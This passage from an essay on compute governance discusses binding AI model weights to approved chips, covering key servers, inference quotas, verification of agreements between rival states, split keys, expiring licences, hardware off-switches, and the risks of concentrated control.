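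The conditions also give the exporting country power that a chip export licence doesn't. Once chips have arrived, their seller can't easily get them back. A bound model needs its key again after every restart, so if the host country seized the building and moved the machines, the model would stop working. To keep using the model, the host would have to extract the key or the weights while the chips were running, or break into a chip's protected environment later and impersonate that chip.

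A capable state may be able to get around the key server's controls, because the trusted execution environments now on sale don't protect against physical attacks. A government that sees the host country as a possible opponent should therefore not rely on the key server alone. It might allow older models to run abroad and keep the newest at home until chips are harder to break into.

### Licensing large-scale inference

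A regulator could also license how much inference a company runs. Some dangers, such as mass fraud or large numbers of agents acting together, grow with the number of copies of a model that are running, but training thresholds don't depend on how many people use the model.

The list of chips permitted to run a bound model can also serve as a quota. Suppose the regulator requires a licence to run a certain model on more than 5,000 chips. At the speeds in the earlier examples, 5,000 chips can run 100,000 agents. The key server enforces the limit by not giving a key to the 5,001st chip. If testers discover a dangerous ability after release, the regulator can order the developer to cut the list from 50,000 chips to 5,000, and the most important users can keep the service. Without binding, the regulator would have to trust the developer's account of how many copies it runs.

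A limit on the number of chips becomes looser over time. If new software doubles the speed, the same 5,000 chips can run 200,000 agents, and newer chips raise the number again. The regulator would have to revise the limit regularly or state it in tokens and rely on meters. Companies might also split up to stay below the threshold, but if they all need keys for the same model, the regulator can easily detect this by adding up the chips on every list.

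The strongest argument against such licences is that they would cover only the models that developers have bound to chips. A customer who finds the licensed service slow or expensive can rent a server and run an open-weight model, which may be only a few months behind. If many customers did this, the regulator would know less than before about where inference happens. A licence makes more sense for abilities that open models don't yet have, and should probably end when open models catch up.

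### An agreement between rival states

Two rival states might agree to deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security and judging them manageable. The 2025 study of verifying international agreements by Baker, Kulp and colleagues gives this example and describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Several methods together are harder to defeat than any one of them, but many of the technologies are not yet built or well tested.

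Binding could support such a rule by limiting an untested model to a few hundred chips in a laboratory. After the evaluation, both sides would approve a longer list of chips. An inspector who found the model on a chip that was not on the list would know that someone had broken the rule.

A list of approved chips is hard to rely on in an agreement between states, because the state under inspection trained the model. If an American laboratory encrypts its weights for 500 chips and shows the list to China, Chinese inspectors have no reason to believe that the laboratory didn't keep an unencrypted copy. American inspectors would have the same problem with a Chinese laboratory. A developer that binds its own model to chips to prevent theft doesn't have this problem, because it knows whether it kept an unencrypted copy.

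Encrypting the weights throughout training, on chips that both states monitor, would solve this for future models. For existing models, the states would have to keep track of all their large groups of AI chips, listed or not, a much larger task that binding was supposed to avoid. Binding might still help both states keep criminal groups and third countries from stealing dangerous models, which neither state wants.

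Each side would have to reveal a good deal:

| Evidence for the inspector | What it gives away | How to give away less |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and addresses of the permitted chips | The size of the computing fleet, and targets in a war | Hand over digests and open only the entries that inspectors pick |
| The software that loads and runs the model | Trade secrets and possible security flaws | Let inspectors examine it only in a secure room |
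| The key server's log | When and where the state is expanding its use | Report monthly totals and check a sample |
| Samples of network traffic | Users' conversations | Recompute the answers in a sealed facility |

Under an agreement between rivals, each side would record every chip's identity and address, add a long random number to each entry, and give the other side only a digest (a cryptographic hash) of each entry. The random number stops the rival from identifying an entry by trying every likely serial number and address. Inspectors then choose some digests, and the owner has to disclose those entries and let them visit the chips. If 200 of 10,000 entries were false, 150 visits would very probably expose at least one of them, and the rival would learn no more than 150 addresses. An owner who hid only a single server would probably not be caught.

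Arms control offers a precedent for the list. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, gave every long-range missile a unique identifier. The two countries regularly exchanged data on their missiles, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Even a well-designed system depends on both sides wanting to continue. AI would also be harder to inspect than missiles, because a model can be copied in a quarter of an hour.

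Neither state could trust certificates from the other's chip maker, so they would need to rely more on visits, jointly built devices and simple equipment that both could examine.

### Who controls the permitted set

Whoever can add chips to the list and remove them decides who can run the model. If they add a chip without telling the inspector, the inspector's map of where inference happens will be wrong.

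The developer is the obvious choice to control the list of chips. It has the weights, probably runs a key server already and loses money if someone steals the model. Controlling the list gives the developer little new power over customers of a closed model, because it can already close their accounts. It gives the developer more new power over a company that runs the model on its own machines, which would otherwise keep working after a dispute. An outside inspector can't rely on a list that the developer can change alone, since the developer might have reasons to hide some of its chips.

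If a chip maker such as Nvidia withdrew its certificate for a chip, every key server that checks certificates would refuse that chip, whichever model it was meant to run. Nvidia knows its hardware best and can fix firmware flaws, but it might be slow to remove a large customer's chips. A developer that uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia would depend on three makers, each with its own rules.

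Unlike either company, a government can require inspections, punish false reports and demand that developers treat customers equally. It can also abuse the list by removing another country's chips during a trade dispute or by punishing domestic companies it dislikes. Its policy may also change quickly, as the short-lived American rule on model weights shows. A foreign hospital that plans to use a model for ten years would have reason to worry that the next election might change the rules.

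Several parties could share control of the list so that none can change it alone. One method is to split the key that unlocks the model. With Shamir's secret sharing, invented in 1979, any two of three parties can recover a secret, but one alone learns nothing. The secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives its own point elsewhere on the line. Any two parties can work out the line from their points, but one party can't because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

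With small numbers, let the secret be 7, the line be y = 7 + 3x, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three parties receive

y(1) = 10, y(2) = 2, y(3) = 5.

Together, the first and second parties can calculate the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which has the remainder 3. The secret is therefore 10 − 3 = 7. The second party alone has only the number 2, which fits any secret from 0 to 10 equally well.

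To unlock a model, a chip would send its attestation to three key servers, run for example by the developer, the developer's government and a foreign partner. Each server checks the chip against its own copy of the list and, if the check passes, sends its share of the key in encrypted form. The chip combines two shares inside its trusted execution environment, so no server ever has the whole key. A party that wanted to add a secret chip would need one of the others to cooperate.

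Splitting the key among several parties controls its use but not its creation. If the developer generated the key and kept a copy, requiring the other parties' shares would restrict everyone except the developer. A chip's trusted execution environment would therefore have to generate the key, split it and erase the original, using a program that all the parties had checked. The developer would also have to delete its unencrypted copies of the weights, and the other parties would have to trust that it had done so.

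A public log can make any of these choices safer. Web browsers already use such logs to catch false certificates for websites. The key servers would accept a change to the list only after its digest appeared in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. A controller could still add a chip, but not secretly.

### Expiring licences

With the simplest kind of key server, removing a chip from the list takes effect only when the chip next restarts, so an operator who knows this will avoid restarting it.

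An expiring licence solves part of the problem, because whoever controls the list can remove a chip by not renewing its licence. The key server sends the chip a signed message with the chip's identity, the model's name and an end date. The loading program in the trusted execution environment checks the message and erases the weights from memory if the end date passes without a renewal.

The length of a chip's licence limits how many tokens it can produce after it is removed. If 200 chips disappear just after their licences are renewed, they can produce at most 17 billion more tokens with one-day licences and about 121 billion with seven-day licences.

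The chip also needs a reliable measure of time. Its owner can set back the server's clock, so the program should measure time inside the chip, perhaps by counting the chip's cycles. Alternatively, a licence could cover a fixed amount of work. A chip might be licensed for a billion tokens and stop once it has used them, whatever the date.

To stop old licences from being reused, the chip can generate a new random number for each renewal and accept only a licence that contains it. This works without an internet connection, because someone can carry the request and the licence on a USB stick. A military data centre with no outside network could therefore still use a bound model, though its operators would have to ask for permission regularly.

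### Off-switches in the hardware

A licence check run by software works only while the software is secure. An embedded off-switch moves the check into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't work without a valid licence. In 2025, the researcher James Petrie published a design that puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block checks the licence independently and stops part of the chip's work if the licence is missing, so an attacker would have to disable a great many blocks instead of a single switch.

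Such a switch requires new chips, and about 20 million chips already exist without one. It also does more than binding requires, because an expired chip licence can stop everything the chip does, including work unrelated to the dangerous model, whereas an expired model licence stops only one model on the chip.

An off-switch matters most for hidden chips, and to work on them it has to stop the chip by default unless the chip regularly receives a licence to continue. A switch that relied on sending an "off" signal would fail, because a smuggler who has moved a server to a secret building can leave it disconnected from the internet, or block messages from the key server and let other traffic through. The controller would receive no reply and not know whether the chip had stopped. If the chip needs regular licences, hiding it from the network cuts off its supply.

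Even then, the switch affects only the hardware that contains it. Someone who has extracted the weights can run them on older chips that need no licence. If the licensing authority's signing key leaks, anyone who obtains it can issue licences to any chip, so the key needs at least as much protection as the weights.

### Foreign buyers, Nvidia and China

Foreign buyers may not want hardware or models that another country can turn off. A ministry that uses an American model in its tax offices would have to consider what happens in a dispute with Washington, and a Chinese or European supplier could advertise that its products can't be turned off this way. If enough buyers changed suppliers, inspectors would be able to locate less of the world's inference.

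Supporters of the Chip Security Act expect the opposite effect. According to a draft published by the US House of Representatives in July 2025, better detection of smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Under the June 2026 text, the Commerce Department would recommend which controls it could relax for chips with the mechanisms. A buyer in Malaysia might well accept hourly pings in return for faster delivery. Accepting a switch that can stop the chips is a much bigger concession, and the argument for pings doesn't justify it.

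In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips do not and should not contain kill switches or back doors (hidden ways into a system). He argued that any built-in control would give hackers a weakness to exploit, and cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. He did not object to software for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner controls it.

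The argument is strong against a secret remote command but weaker against a location check, which lets an inspector measure a delay but not read data or stop the chip. An expiring licence falls between the two, because it is openly documented and gives nobody access to the user's data, but creates a signing key whose loss or misuse could stop thousands of machines. Splitting that key among several parties reduces the danger. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require its tracking tool for some foreign customers also suggests that the company accepts checks that owners can't refuse, as long as the chips keep working.

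Chinese officials have taken the possibility of hidden controls seriously. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, the chip designed for the Chinese market, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. The regulator published no technical evidence of one, and may also have wanted to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. But its worry had some basis, because a buyer can't examine the billions of transistors in a finished chip, and American politicians were openly discussing how to add controls.

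China would probably reject any arrangement based on American chips, keys and landmarks. Chinese inspectors could run their own landmarks and choose which chips to visit. They would still have to trust the chipmaker's claim that each identity key exists in only one chip, or settle for methods that don't depend on the chips.

### Users' freedom and concentrated power

Binding also restricts lawful users. A company that buys a machine and a copy of a model normally expects to be able to move the model to a better machine, study it, or keep using it after the seller goes bankrupt. With a bound model, it would need permission for each of these. An academic could examine the weights for hidden flaws only if the loading program allowed it.

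Customers of closed models would lose little freedom through binding, because they never receive the weights. They might gain some, since a developer that won't hand over an unencrypted copy may agree to place an encrypted one on the customer's own chips. People who object to binding could still use open-weight models. This argument assumes that binding is voluntary or limited to a few dangerous models. If a law required it for every capable model, nobody could lawfully publish those models' weights, and the public would lose both the models and a good deal of independent research.

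A more serious objection is that the lists could concentrate power. A body that controls them for the leading models could decide which companies, universities and countries can use those models. It might begin by excluding criminals and later exclude political opponents. Baker and colleagues want safeguards against this danger in verification generally. For a list of chips, these could include published grounds for removal, a notice period, a right of appeal to a court and a rule that several parties must agree.

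Some of the safeguards make the list slower to use. If thieves have taken a rack of chips, the controller should stop renewing their licences within hours, which a 30-day notice period would prevent. The rules could let one party suspend a chip for a few days but require a second party's agreement to remove it permanently. The first party could still harm a rival by suspending its chips just before an important launch, so it should have to pay for the damage if the other parties disagree with the suspension.

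A handful of companies already decide who may use the most capable closed models, with no public log of their decisions and no way to appeal them. A shared list could spread that power among more parties, but a list run by one government would probably concentrate it further.

### What happens if the key server fails

A fire, a cyberattack or a bad software update at the key server can stop even chips that have already loaded the model, if their licences are set to expire.

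Splitting the key among several servers can reduce this risk, but only if the model needs fewer shares than there are servers. Suppose each server is unavailable 1% of the time, and attackers have a 5% chance of taking it over in a given year. If the servers fail independently, the results are:

| Servers whose shares a chip needs | Time without enough servers | Chance per year that attackers control enough servers |
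|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three servers protects against both theft and outages better than relying on a single server. Requiring all three gives the best protection against theft, but any one party can then stop the model by switching off its server, which a hostile partner might want to do. The figures are too optimistic if all the servers use the same software, because one flaw could then disable or expose all of them.

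Longer licences also help chips keep running through outages. If chips receive seven-day licences and renew them every day, each chip always has at least six days left, so users won't notice an outage that engineers repair within that time. But a stolen chip can then run for up to a week. An operator could give month-long licences to a hospital's chips and one-day licences to chips in a less secure building. Few thieves would gain much from a month with one hospital server, but a foreign government that wanted time to attack the chip physically might find it very useful.
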